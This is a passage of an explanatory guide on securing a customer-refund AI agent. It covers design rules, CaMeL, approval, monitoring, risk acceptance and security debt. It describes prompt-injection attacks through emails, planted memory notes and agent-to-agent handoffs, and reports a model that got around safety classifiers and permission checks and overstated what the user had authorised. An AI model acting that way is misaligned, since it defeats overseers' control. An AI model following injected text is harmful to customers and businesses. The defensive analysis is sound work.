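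- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. Property C also includes changes such as payments and deletions, so the rule applies to a fraudulent refund as well as a leaked address.

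Meta gives examples of what is lost with each choice. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details has A and B, so it must ask before it books anything. A research assistant that browses freely has A and C, so it works in a browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. An internal coding agent with B and C may read only material from trusted authors. An agent can also change modes during a session, for example by browsing first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens private files.

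The refund agent has all three properties. The shop can't remove A, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. Without B, it couldn't look up orders, and without C, it could only draft replies and refund requests for staff to send. As designed, it issues refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval, so it complies only if the shop counts the refund tool's fixed checks as reliable validation. That would be generous, because the tool checks the amount and the order's refund history but not whether the parcel went missing.

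Meta doesn't publish any measurement of how much the rule reduces task performance. The rule mostly limits autonomy, and how much depends on how often a person has to step in. Meta accepts that some useful agents won't fit the rule, such as background processes where approvals would be disruptive. The rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, and Meta presents it as a supplement to ordinary measures such as least privilege.

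### CaMeL

CaMeL is a design that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check each tool call against a security policy.

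For the refund agent, the program might go like this:

1. Have the quarantined model extract the order number from the email.
2. Look up the order and its tracking record.
3. If the tracking record says that the parcel is lost, request a refund. Otherwise, pass the claim to staff.

An email that tells the agent to send customer records to another address would fail, because the program has no such step and the model reading the email can't add one.

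The email can still affect the data inside the plan. A fraudster could give somebody else's order number, for example, and the program would look it up. The policies exist for cases like this, and one might allow a refund only if the order belongs to the verified sender. But CaMeL cannot stop a lie that fits the plan and satisfies the policies. If the plan pays refunds on the customer's word, a customer could falsely claim that a delivered television arrived smashed and still be paid.

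Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task success, using 112 multi-step professional tasks and five models of varying strength. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the loss arises because CaMeL's planner has to know the format of a tool's output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and then decide what to do next. The researchers had to add full descriptions of what each tool returns, and a team adopting CaMeL would have to do the same.

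They also tested security, using 949 attack cases for each model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. CaMeL cut GPT-4.1's rate from 36.1 per cent to 0.5, but GPT-5.5's was already 0.0 per cent without it. On that evidence alone, a team using GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks with CaMeL and be no more secure. But these attacks did not adapt to the model, and the researchers note that people broke every leading model in larger competitions. Opus 5's jump to 90.93 per cent supports their caution. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so a cleverer attacker should gain much less against it.

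The few attacks that still worked all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, an agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then put a summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the "untrusted" label was lost as data passed between them, so the third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

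As a remedy, the researchers send instructions and data between agents separately, and the software refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack succeeded with this in place, but task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. All of these tests ran without security policies. Strict policies would probably block more attacks on the data, but also more legitimate tasks.

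The refund agent would be a reasonable candidate for CaMeL because most claims follow the same few steps. A general office assistant would lose more functionality under CaMeL because its next step often depends on what it has just read.

### Human approval

A person who approves an agent's actions can notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as a customer whose story keeps changing. Approval works best for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo. Its weakness is that people stop checking. Meta says an agent that follows the company's rule can still fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning.

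Approval takes more staff time as the number of requests grows. Suppose a third of the shop's 10,000 monthly emails led to a refund request and a careful check took three minutes. Checking them all would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A supervisor who had to fit this around other duties would soon be spending ten seconds on each request, so the approval step would still delay refunds but provide little protection.

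The $200 threshold limits the number of approval requests, and the evidence on the approval screen lets the supervisor check a claim without relying on the agent's summary. The shop can measure how well approval works by adding a few invented claims with obvious faults each month. If the supervisor approves half of them, the threat model should assume approval stops about half of false claims. Raising the threshold for low-value goods might then improve security by leaving more time for each remaining request.

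### Logs, alerts and stop switches

Logs don't prevent attacks by themselves, but people can use them to find out what happened, and with alerts they can notice an attack while it is still happening. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and monitoring for failed calls. Attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right, so a run of failed calls may be the first sign of one.

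Monitoring can also catch an agent getting around its other controls. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started further agents with permission checks switched off. In all these cases, which made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model was trying to finish the user's task. An organisation relying only on permission checks might have missed them.

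Alerts fail when there are too many, when nobody is on duty, or when the harmful action looks normal. An alert would catch the Elm Street fraud only if it counted refunds by street. Full logs also contain customers' personal details, so they need protection too.

How much an alert saves depends on how fast the agent can act. If the refund agent could pay one wrongful $200 refund a minute, and someone took half an hour to notice and stop it, the shop would lose $6,000. A limit of ten refunds an hour would cap that loss at $2,000.

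The stop switch should work from outside the agent, by cancelling its keys and making the refund tool reject new requests. Telling the agent to stop may not work, because an attacker may already control its prompt. Engineers should test the switch before launch and check what happens to payments already in the queue and to any other agents this one has started. Staff also need a way to answer customers by hand while the agent is off, or they will hesitate to use the switch.

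### Rollback

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, usually from a backup. It can restore changed or deleted data, such as the delivery addresses in the customer database, but it cannot recall leaked records or sent emails, or reverse most refunds.

Rollback is much less useful when the backup is old or recovery is slow, as PocketOS found. Engineers can remove a planted note from the refund agent's memory by restoring an old copy, but they have to know when the note arrived, and they lose every genuine note written since. If each note includes a record of the email it came from, they can delete the planted one and then look for refunds that relied on it.

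A delay before actions that can't be undone, like Railway's 48-hour wait before deletions, can give some of the same protection. The shop could hold refunds until the next morning, so a supervisor who spots twenty claims from one street can cancel them before the money goes out. Honest customers would also wait a day longer for their refunds.

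## Deciding which remaining risks to accept

The refund agent still faces threats that the controls have made less likely or less damaging but haven't eliminated. For each one, someone has to decide whether the shop should launch the agent anyway.

### The four choices

The shop can respond to the emails that trick the agent into paying a refund in four ways. It can reduce the risk by lowering the $200 cap, or avoid it by letting the agent draft refunds but never pay them. It can transfer part of the loss to an insurer. Or it can accept the risk, launch the agent and expect to lose some money. NIST (2024) adds a fifth option, sharing a risk with another party.

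Unless the shop avoids a risk completely, it has to accept some of it. A lower cap still allows smaller losses, and the shop usually has to pay the first part of any insured loss.

### What makes acceptance a decision

A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to run a system with a stated residual risk. For example, a shop manager might accept the risk that an agent will make false claims after reading the test results, agreeing to a stated loss and setting a date to reassess it. A shop that launches the same agent without anyone having thought about false claims has the same weaknesses but has not made a risk acceptance.

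US federal agencies follow a formal process for this, set out in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The system's owner assembles the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a plan of action and milestones for correcting the weaknesses the assessors found. A senior manager, the authorising official, then decides whether the system may go live. According to NIST's FAQ on this step (2021), the official can delegate the preparation but not the decision. The official can attach conditions, and the permission has an end date unless the agency continually reviews the system.

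NIST does not allow a system's owner to be its authorising official, because of the conflict of interest. In the shop, the support manager wants the agent to clear a backlog of complaints, and the finance manager owns the refund tool. The managing director, who is responsible for the shop's money and owns neither the agent nor the tool, should therefore sign off on the remaining risks.

Under the University of Cincinnati's *Risk Acceptance* policy, the business owner accepts the risk and the security office must approve the decision. This guards less well against conflicts of interest, but it also involves two parties and gives the business owner final responsibility. That is fairer to security staff, who can estimate how often a trick will work but have no authority over the money. Coyne (2026) warns in *The CISO's New Liability Problem* that security chiefs already face extra liability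 when agents act unexpectedly.

Requiring more signatures on a risk acceptance form does not necessarily add scrutiny. Queens College's *QC Risk Acceptance Form* (2023) lists seven approvers, from the project owner to the president, and the last could easily assume that the other six had read it carefully.

The college also requires a compensating control, a substitute measure for when the preferred control is missing or too weak. On the *Risk Acceptance Form* (2020) from UW System, Wisconsin's public universities, applicants must explain whether the substitute leaves a higher, lower or equal risk. This is useful because a team could otherwise name any measure that happens to exist.

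Queens College limits each acceptance to a year. UT Austin's rules for systems that anyone on the internet can reach also require a new review when the system, its owner or the risk changes materially. A pending request does not count as permission. For an agent, material changes matter more than the expiry date, because a new model or tool can make last month's evidence irrelevant.

### Two decisions for the refund agent

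The shop expects 240 hostile emails a year. Each has an estimated 2 per cent chance of winning a refund of up to $200, so the average yearly loss is at most:

240 × 0.02 × $200 = $960

That is about five wrongful refunds a year. If the attempts are independent, more than nine years in ten will have between one and nine wrongful refunds. Checking every refund request by hand would cost far more than $960 in staff time, so the managing director can reasonably accept this risk.

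The theft of customer records is different. Suppose one hostile email in 1,000 would make the agent export all 50,000 records to an attacker. The repeated-attempts formula then gives a chance of at least one theft of about 21 per cent in a year and about 70 per cent over five years. If a theft cost the shop $2 million, or $40 a record, the average yearly loss would be about $430,000.

A model twice as hard to trick would still leave a yearly chance of about 11 per cent. Insurance might repay some of the money but would not make customers' addresses private again. The shop should therefore avoid the risk by removing the agent's bulk access.

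The engineers already have a ticket to address this by limiting the agent to one customer's record per email. The program that will hold the database key could have a bug, and someone could still steal the key from it, so those threats need their own ratings. The launch should wait if the ticket is late.

### How far to trust the numbers

Suppose the 2 per cent estimate comes from a test in which 8 of 400 varied hostile emails led to a refund. Allowing for chance, the true rate for emails like these could be from about 0.9 to 3.9 per cent, which means a yearly loss of roughly $430 to $1,900. Real fraudsters may also be better at this than the shop's testers.

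The 0.1 per cent estimate is much harder to check. The shop would have to run about 3,000 varied attacks without a single success to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was lower. The $2 million is an assumption about legal costs, staff time and lost customers, and nobody can test it in advance.

Ranum, in *The Anatomy of Security Disasters*, objects to this whole style of reasoning. Security staff don't know the odds as they would at a roulette wheel, so they guess, and the decision then depends on who argues better or knows the right executive. That is a fair description of many meetings. But the shop has to decide somehow, and writing down the guesses at least lets people see whether a different guess would have changed the decision:

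| | Chance ten times lower | Estimate | Chance ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds, average yearly loss | $96 | $960 | $9,600 |
| Theft of all records, yearly chance | 2.4% | 21% | 91% |
| Theft of all records, average yearly loss | $47,000 | $430,000 | $1.8 million |

Both decisions would stay the same if the estimates were ten times too high or too low. The shop could afford to lose $9,600, and an average loss of $47,000 a year is still too much for a risk that the engineers can remove. When an error of this size would reverse a decision, the team needs better evidence or a control that caps the loss.

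Averages can also make a rare disaster look manageable. The shop's average loss is $430,000 a year, but it would lose nothing in most years and $2 million in a bad one, which might close it.

Even a good estimate can go out of date. Venables (2026), in *The Vulnpocalypse*, points out that many old weaknesses have gone unexploited because attackers lacked the resources to exploit them all, and that this may change as attackers automate more of their work. The shop's figure of 240 hostile emails a year could also rise, especially if one fraudster shares a trick that works.

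### The completed record

The shop's acceptance covers only the wrongful refunds:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A hostile email makes the agent pay a refund of up to $200 that the shop does not owe |
| Not covered | Planted notes, double payments and any leak of customer data |
| Expected loss | $960 a year; $48,000 if all 240 emails succeed |
| Evidence | 8 of 400 hostile test emails won a refund, on the model version and prompt now in use |
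| Existing controls | $200 cap; one unapproved refund per order; tested stop switch |
| Preferred control | The refund tool compares each claim with the tracking record before it pays |
| Compensating control | Every Monday, support staff check each refund on a parcel that the courier scanned as delivered |
| Plan of action | The engineering lead adds the preferred control by 31 March 2027 |
| Conditions | Nobody raises the cap or gives the agent a new tool; the Monday check takes place every week |
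| Events that cancel it | Three confirmed wrongful refunds in a calendar month; a new model version; a breach of any condition |
| Requested by | Support manager, with written advice from the security engineer |
| Accepted by | Managing director, 11 January 2027 |
| Expires | 11 July 2027 |
| After expiry or cancellation | The refund tool pays nothing without a person's approval |

The limit of three refunds is based on the estimate. With 20 hostile emails a month and a 2 per cent success rate, three or more should succeed by chance in less than 1 per cent of months. If three or more do succeed in a month, the estimate is probably wrong, or someone has found a trick and is reusing it.

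The Monday check will miss some cases. If a customer falsely claims that a television arrived smashed, the delivery scan will be genuine and staff may have no way to disprove the damage. The confirmed count will therefore be too low, which is a reason to keep the limit strict.

The engineers should put the expiry date in the refund tool's settings. Then, even if everyone forgets the record, the tool will start passing refund requests to staff on 12 July, which will give the support manager a strong reason to ask for a new decision. A date that exists only in a document is much easier to ignore, and expired risk acceptances are one source of security debt.

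### Releasing the agent in stages

The managing director does not have to choose between no agent and a fully working one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and taking them away again after failures. The refund agent could have three stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Before moving up | Reasons to move back |
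|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads emails and orders, and records what it would have done; staff answer every customer | On 1,000 claims that staff also decide, it proposes no refund the shop does not owe | It obtains a record other than the sender's: staff switch it off |
| Drafts for approval | Writes replies and refund requests; staff approve or reject each one | For a month, staff reject fewer than 1 in 100 drafts and catch at least 9 in 10 deliberate errors | Staff find a serious error that they had approved: return to read-only |
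| Limited action | Pays refunds of up to $50, and later up to $200; larger ones need approval | After three months at $50 with no cancelling event, the cap rises to $200 | Any event that cancels the acceptance: return to drafts |

If the agent handled 1,000 claims without error, the shop could be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate was below about 0.3 per cent. If a third of the 10,000 monthly emails led to refund requests, the agent could still issue about ten wrongful refunds a month, which is why the first cap is only $50.

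The middle stage takes the most staff time. Checking drafts for all 10,000 emails would be more than a full-time job, so the shop could give the agent a tenth of them. Checking the 330 or so refund requests at three minutes each would take about 17 hours a month.

Seeing no fraud attempts in an early stage is little evidence that the agent can resist them. Fraudsters gain nothing by attacking an agent that can't make payments, so the team has to send its own hostile emails at every stage. An agent with read-only access can still leak records, so the team also has to remove the bulk access before the first stage begins.

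Different actions can also be at different stages. Zeltser's *Articles on Risk Management* describes a "Security Autonomy Matrix" for AI agents that do security work, in which an organisation sets the agent's authority separately for each kind of action. The refund agent might send parcel updates by itself while it still drafts every refund.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

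Existing tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly match real conditions. The agencies think these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. More autonomy also increases the harm from any design mistake. For these reasons, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until tests and standards improve.

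They also suggest looking for simpler solutions, including dropping low-value processes. The shop could use a few lines of ordinary code to refund every parcel that the courier declares lost. The agent would then handle only the claims that require interpreting an email.

Many organisations already go further than the guidance allows. According to its own opening, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. There is a reasonable case for going further, though nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the guidance.

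People make mistakes too. If the shop's staff wrongly pay ten claims a month and the agent would wrongly pay five, keeping the agent out doesn't make the shop safer. Controls can also change how risky a task is. For this agent, paying refunds under a cap is much less risky than reading records with a database key that opens everything, even though paying refunds sounds more dangerous.

The comparison with staff is only convincing if the shop has measured staff errors, and many organisations haven't. Agents' errors are also more likely to repeat, because a wording that fools the agent once may keep working until someone notices, while a fraudster who fools one employee may fail with the next.

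The advice is a good rule for a first release, but it is too vague to settle harder cases because the agencies define neither "low-risk" nor "non-sensitive". The refund agent is arguably low-risk because of its caps and narrow access, but its work is sensitive because it reads customers' names and addresses even at the read-only stage. If the shop launches the agent, the managing director should record that this departs from official advice, and why.

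### When acceptance becomes routine

Critics of risk acceptance worry that organisations sign off on whatever they already planned to do. The most quoted evidence is a figure from Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026), which reports that 75 per cent of organisations knowingly deploy vulnerable code. For the report, the research firm Censuswide surveyed 2,350 security chiefs, application security managers and developers in 14 countries between 10 and 30 March 2026.

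According to *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*, the 75 per cent combines those who do this "often" with those who do it "sometimes". The figure was 81 per cent a year earlier, and Cybersecurity Dive put it at about two-thirds in 2024, so there is no steady trend.

Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* gives respondents' reasons for doing so: 30 per cent believed compensating controls were sufficient, 27 per cent were trying to meet a deadline, and others hoped that nobody would discover the flaw. Those who relied on compensating controls may have properly accepted the risk, but hoping that attackers won't notice a flaw is neglect.

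The survey can't show how much of this behaviour is careless, because it doesn't separate trivial flaws from serious ones or signed decisions from unrecorded ones. A company with an excellent acceptance process could still answer "sometimes". Checkmarx also sells tools for finding vulnerable code.

One comparison in its announcement is particularly hard to interpret. Among companies where AI writes more than 80 per cent of production code, 47 per cent ship known vulnerabilities, compared with 14 per cent of those where it writes 20 per cent or less. Both figures are far below 75 per cent, so they probably use a narrower definition, which the announcement doesn't give.

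Datadog (2026), another vendor, found that 87 per cent of organisations had at least one known, exploitable vulnerability in services they were running. This shows how common such flaws are, but not whether anyone at those organisations had decided to accept the risk.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from medical technology. Gates draws on decades of work in and around the field in *Root of Trust*, a column on medical device security. According to Shostack's summary, Gates argues in a later article, "The Death of Security Risk Management", that current risk management for medical devices isn't working.

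Allani (2026), in *Medical Device Defence*, describes one way risk acceptance can fail. Nobody follows up a hospital's security exception, so it "becomes permanent by default". When hospitals ask manufacturers about known vulnerabilities, the manufacturers most often don't reply. Allani blames divided responsibility and wants specific parties to have duties backed by penalties, such as deadlines for security fixes as a condition of selling a device.

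AI has revealed many flaws, but Loughlin (2026) argues in *AI Didn't Break Vulnerability Management* that poor analysis of their context is a far bigger problem than their number. On that view, organisations should keep assessing risks but pay more attention to what each weakness could lead to.

These criticisms apply to risk acceptances that are easy to sign and forget, but less to one whose expiry switches off unapproved payments. The shop can also make it easier to say no. On the Louisiana Division of Administration's *Risk Acceptance Form*, for example, managers must say whether they agree with the stated risk and whether they can propose a better option. If the shop's managing director has signed every request for a year without changing a condition or asking for more evidence, the signature is probably a formality.

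### Risks the shop cannot accept for others

The managing director can accept a $960 loss for the shop, but can't accept the leak of a customer's address on that customer's behalf. The leak could do far more than $40 of harm to someone hiding from a violent former partner. The $2 million estimate covers the shop's losses from a theft but leaves out most of the harm to the people in the records.

NIST's process partly accounts for this by requiring the authorising official to consider risks to individuals and other organisations as well as the agency. If a system handles personal information, a senior privacy official reviews the documents before anyone accepts the risk. The shop could ask whoever handles its data-protection duties to do the same. Signing off on a risk doesn't release the shop from those duties, or from its contracts with suppliers and the payment company.

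A shop that delivers parcels has to know where its customers live, so it cannot eliminate the risk to them. It can collect less data, remove dangers that are practical to remove, tell customers promptly about a breach and help them afterwards. It should not save money by leaving customers exposed.

Harm to customers can even appear as a gain in an expected-loss calculation. If the agent wrongly refuses a $150 refund for a lost parcel, the shop keeps $150, and the error never appears in its fraud figures. The team should therefore test for wrongful refusals as carefully as for wrongful payments, and tell every customer who is refused how to reach a person who can overturn the decision.

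## How deployed AI tools build up security debt

Once the refund agent is live, the engineers move on to other projects, and the weaknesses they put off fixing remain. Security debt means known or foreseeable weaknesses that an organisation leaves in its running systems to deal with later. The managing director's risk acceptance is a small debt that the shop took on deliberately, with an end date and a planned fix. Most security debt around AI agents builds up with much less thought.

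### From technical debt to security debt

The idea that programmers now call technical debt comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a paper about a program for managing cash investments. In it, Cunningham (1992) compared releasing the first version of some code to borrowing money. The team gets its product out sooner, which does no harm if it soon rewrites the code properly. Otherwise the poor code slows all later work, and Cunningham counted the lost time as interest.

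Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, applied the idea to security in Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011). In this model, the debt consists of the vulnerabilities in a program, and the interest rate depends on things the developers can't control, such as the cost of a breach and how badly attackers want to get in. To estimate the cost of the debt for a financial firm with 100,000 customer records, Wysopal multiplied a 15.5 per cent yearly chance of a breach through SQL injection by a breach cost of $248 a record, which gave an expected loss of about $3.8 million. He admitted that the estimate was tenuous, since the 15.5 per cent came partly from a survey average that covered very different companies.

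*Fixes to Wysopal's Application Security Debt Metric* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011) defines the principal of security debt as the cost of fixing the flaws, and the interest as the loss from any breaches in the meantime. For the refund agent, the principal includes the engineering time needed to add a check of each claim against the tracking record. The interest is the $960 a year that the shop expects to lose to hostile emails until that check is in place.

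### A broad definition and a measurable one

*Security Debt* (Martinez, Quintano and colleagues, 2021) reviews 22 publications and gives a broad definition of the term. A team takes on security debt, knowingly or not, when it uses a limited solution to reach the level of security its system needs. This can include a missing requirement, a skipped test or a weak component from a supplier. The definition describes the problem well, but two auditors could count very different amounts of debt in the same system.

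Veracode now defines security debt more narrowly, as known vulnerabilities that have stayed open for more than a year. Its scanners record when they first find a flaw and whether it is still there at the next scan, so anyone with the data can count the debt and compare it from year to year.

The narrow definition is precise, but it excludes much of an agent's debt. Under it, a dangerous flaw found last month is not yet debt, and the refund agent could have no debt until it was at least a year old. A code scanner would also be unlikely to flag the database key that opens all 50,000 records, because the key works exactly as the supplier intended. The narrow definition is better for measuring trends in code, but a team needs the broad one to know what security work it has put off for an agent.

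### Where the comparison with money fails

A company with security debt doesn't know how many weaknesses it has, whereas someone with a bank loan knows how much they owe, what interest they pay and when payments are due. Fixing a weakness can take anything from no work, if the company retires the program, to a complete rewrite.

The interest is also irregular. As Martinez and colleagues point out, a company usually pays it only if someone exploits the weakness. It might pay nothing for years and then lose more in a day than the fix would have cost. An attacker can choose that day, and Geer and Wysopal (2013), in *Security Debt*, compare this to a loan that an enemy has bought and can call in at the worst possible moment.

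Vulnerabilities don't add up the way financial debts do. Wysopal's method gave an expected loss of $19.2 million for an application with five SQL injection flaws, and about $5.1 million for an application with one SQL injection flaw and four flaws of another kind. Shostack + Friends Blog argues that the two are about equally likely to be breached, because an attacker needs only one way in. Where an application sits and what it gives access to probably matter more than how many flaws it has.

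Security debt may also fall on organisations that did not create it. Veracode acknowledged in 2011 that software suppliers pass most of their security debt on to their customers.

### How AI tools add debt

The refund agent could pick up debt in several ways during its first year or so.

Permissions often widen under pressure and stay that way. In December, many people write to the shop about presents that somebody else ordered. The program that holds the database key returns only the sender's own record, so the agent can't help them. An engineer adds an exception that lets the agent look up any order by number. The rush ends in January, but the exception remains because removing it might break something and keeping it causes no visible trouble. TechInformed reports that the six-agency guidance tells operators to log changes to an agent's privileges. A log would show when the exception was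 added, but someone would still have to remove it.

The engineer copies the database key onto a laptop to test the exception. The key never expires, so when the laptop has a new user a year later, the forgotten copy still gives access to every customer record.

Staff also add tools after the review. For example, someone connects a translation service so the agent can answer emails in Spanish. It works well, but nobody adds it to the map. Customers' emails now go to a company that the third-party risk team has never assessed, and that company's output goes into the agent's prompt. Whole agents can also come into use unnoticed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) mentions plug-ins, quick internal scripts and features that someone switches on in an existing product.

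A threat model can go out of date even if nobody at the shop changes the agent's code. When the AI company retires the tested model version, the shop cannot rely on its 2 per cent estimate until someone repeats the test. The managing director's risk acceptance, by its written terms, ends when the model version changes. But the refund tool checks only the expiry date, so it will keep paying refunds until someone notices the change and acts.

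Other risk acceptances can expire unnoticed. Suppose the managing director also accepted the risk of using a database supplier that had not named its own suppliers. When that acceptance expires, the database works as before, but the shop is running a risk that nobody currently accepts.

Security debt also builds up when people leave. For example, a marketing analyst sets up a small agent that reads customer reviews every Monday and posts a summary in the staff chat. After the analyst takes another job, the agent keeps running on the analyst's old account. Nobody reads the summaries any more or knows which passwords to cancel.

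Finally, AI-written code can contain flaws. The engineers ask a coding agent to build the approval screen, which shows the supervisor each customer's original email. The code displays the email without first making it safe, so a fraudster can send one containing a script that runs in the supervisor's browser and presses "approve", an attack called cross-site scripting. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI-generated code failed to prevent this attack in 86 per cent of the relevant tests. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the current rate may differ, but the shop should still test the screen.

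Ordinary software can also build up security debt in most of these ways. An agent may do so faster because a new prompt, setting or connection is enough to change what it does.

### Veracode's figures for 2026

The best large-scale data on security debt comes from Veracode's scans of 1.6 million applications, which produced 141.3 million findings.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
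| Organisations with critical security debt | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
| Share of flaws that are both severe and likely to be exploited | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| Applications with any flaw | 80% | 78% |
| Applications with a high-severity flaw | 56% | 51% |
| Time taken to fix half of all flaws | 252 days | 243 days |

The measures in the top four rows got worse, and those in the bottom three improved. Companies are fixing flaws slightly faster, and fewer of their applications have serious ones, but old flaws are accumulating in more places.

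The 82 per cent figure may make the problem look worse than it is, because an organisation seems to count if it has a single old flaw. A bank with 2,000 applications could hardly avoid having one. The share of applications affected, 49 per cent, is a better guide to how widespread the problem is.

Veracode describes the rise from 8.3 to 11.3 per cent as a 36 per cent surge. That is correct as a relative increase, but the figures are shares of all flaws, so they can rise without any new high-risk flaws. If a company with 1,000 flaws, 83 of them high-risk, fixes 265 of the others and none of the 83, its high-risk share rises to 11.3 per cent. The published percentages don't show how much of the increase happened this way.

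Veracode's full report says that 60 per cent of all organisations have critical security debt, up from 50. The summary from the research firm that analysed the data, Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), also gives the figure as 60 per cent of all organisations. In its press release, however, Veracode (2026) calls it a share "of those organizations" that have security debt, and ITPro's *Enterprises still can't get a handle on software security debt* repeats this. That would mean only about 49 per cent of all organisations have critical debt. The press release is almost certainly wrong, so roughly 73 per cent of the organisations with any security debt have critical debt. ITPro also writes that organisations "told Veracode" about their debt, although the figures come from scans, not a survey.

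### Whether AI caused the increase

Veracode's press release says that AI development is introducing new high-risk vulnerability patterns "at scale". The report behind it is more cautious, acknowledging that AI's role was "not explicitly measured in the data". The scanners had no reliable way to tell which code an AI had written. The Cyentia Institute also says the data can't directly measure AI's part in the increase.

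Other causes are also plausible. Companies are scanning more of their software in more ways, so they know about more flaws. Third-party code accounts for 66 per cent of critical debt, and half of the flaws in it are still open after 358 days, partly because updating one library can break another. The rise in high-risk flaws is "likely supply chain related", according to the report.

The timing also limits AI's possible role. A flaw counted as debt in a February 2026 report was already known by early 2025, when AI wrote far less code than it does now. AI could still have contributed indirectly, for example if checking its output took time that developers would otherwise have spent fixing old flaws.

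Veracode has a commercial reason to call the results a crisis. It sells scanning and an AI tool that fixes flaws, and the report recommends AI-assisted fixing and ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the analysts removed some very large batches of supposed fixes that turned out to be scanning mistakes. Veracode's customers may also not be typical of other companies.

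### Surveys of unknown agents

Scans of code can't find an agent that nobody has listed, so the evidence on those comes from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In the previous year, 82 per cent had discovered an agent they didn't know about, and 65 per cent had had at least one incident related to an AI agent. (The match with Veracode's 82 per cent is a coincidence.)

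Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It sells software that finds and manages agents, so it benefits if companies worry about agents they don't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

Eighty-two per cent of respondents reported finding at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT staff had not known about. The press release's headline says that these enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the finding could include simple automations, and an agent is no longer unknown once staff have found it. The figure shows that agents often escape notice at first, but not how many are still hidden.

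Of the respondents, 68 per cent were also highly confident that they could see all or nearly all of their agents. At least half of the respondents must therefore have been confident and also found an unexpected agent. The Cloud Security Alliance regards this confidence as misplaced, though some respondents may have become confident because they had just searched for agents.

The incident figure is less reliable. Every respondent who reported incidents also reported material harm to the business, which is odd because security teams usually deal with many harmless incidents. Respondents may have counted only the harmful ones. In the same month, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey, paid for by the agent security company Zenity, in which 47 per cent of respondents reported an incident. A reasonable summary of the two surveys is that somewhere between half and two-thirds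 of respondents reported an incident, but neither survey used a random sample of companies.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68 per cent of organisations review agents' permissions, but only 21 per cent have a formal process for shutting agents down, and 19 per cent are highly confident that they retire them fully. The Alliance calls the access left behind by agents that aren't fully retired "retirement debt". The marketing analyst's agent would be an example.

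### Twice as much code to review

AI can also add to debt by producing code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Developers' own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase, and the researchers can't tell how much of the rest was also due to AI.

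The number of reviewers grew much less than the amount of code, so the load on each one doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a security flaw can sit in working code for years before anyone has a reason to undo the change. He and colleagues did not count vulnerabilities, and they warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The study can't show whether the number of flaws per change stayed constant, but if it did, twice as many changes would mean twice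 as many flaws.

Developers who adopted AI produced about 44 per cent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only about 12 per cent more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. If old flaws are mostly in old code, AI may speed up new work more than it speeds up fixing them. The company studied had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller changes.

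Open-source projects show a similar lack of scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers did not explicitly review most of the pull requests that people wrote with AI help before closing them. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### The debt balance

A company can track its debt with one line of arithmetic:

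debt next month = debt now + new findings − closed findings

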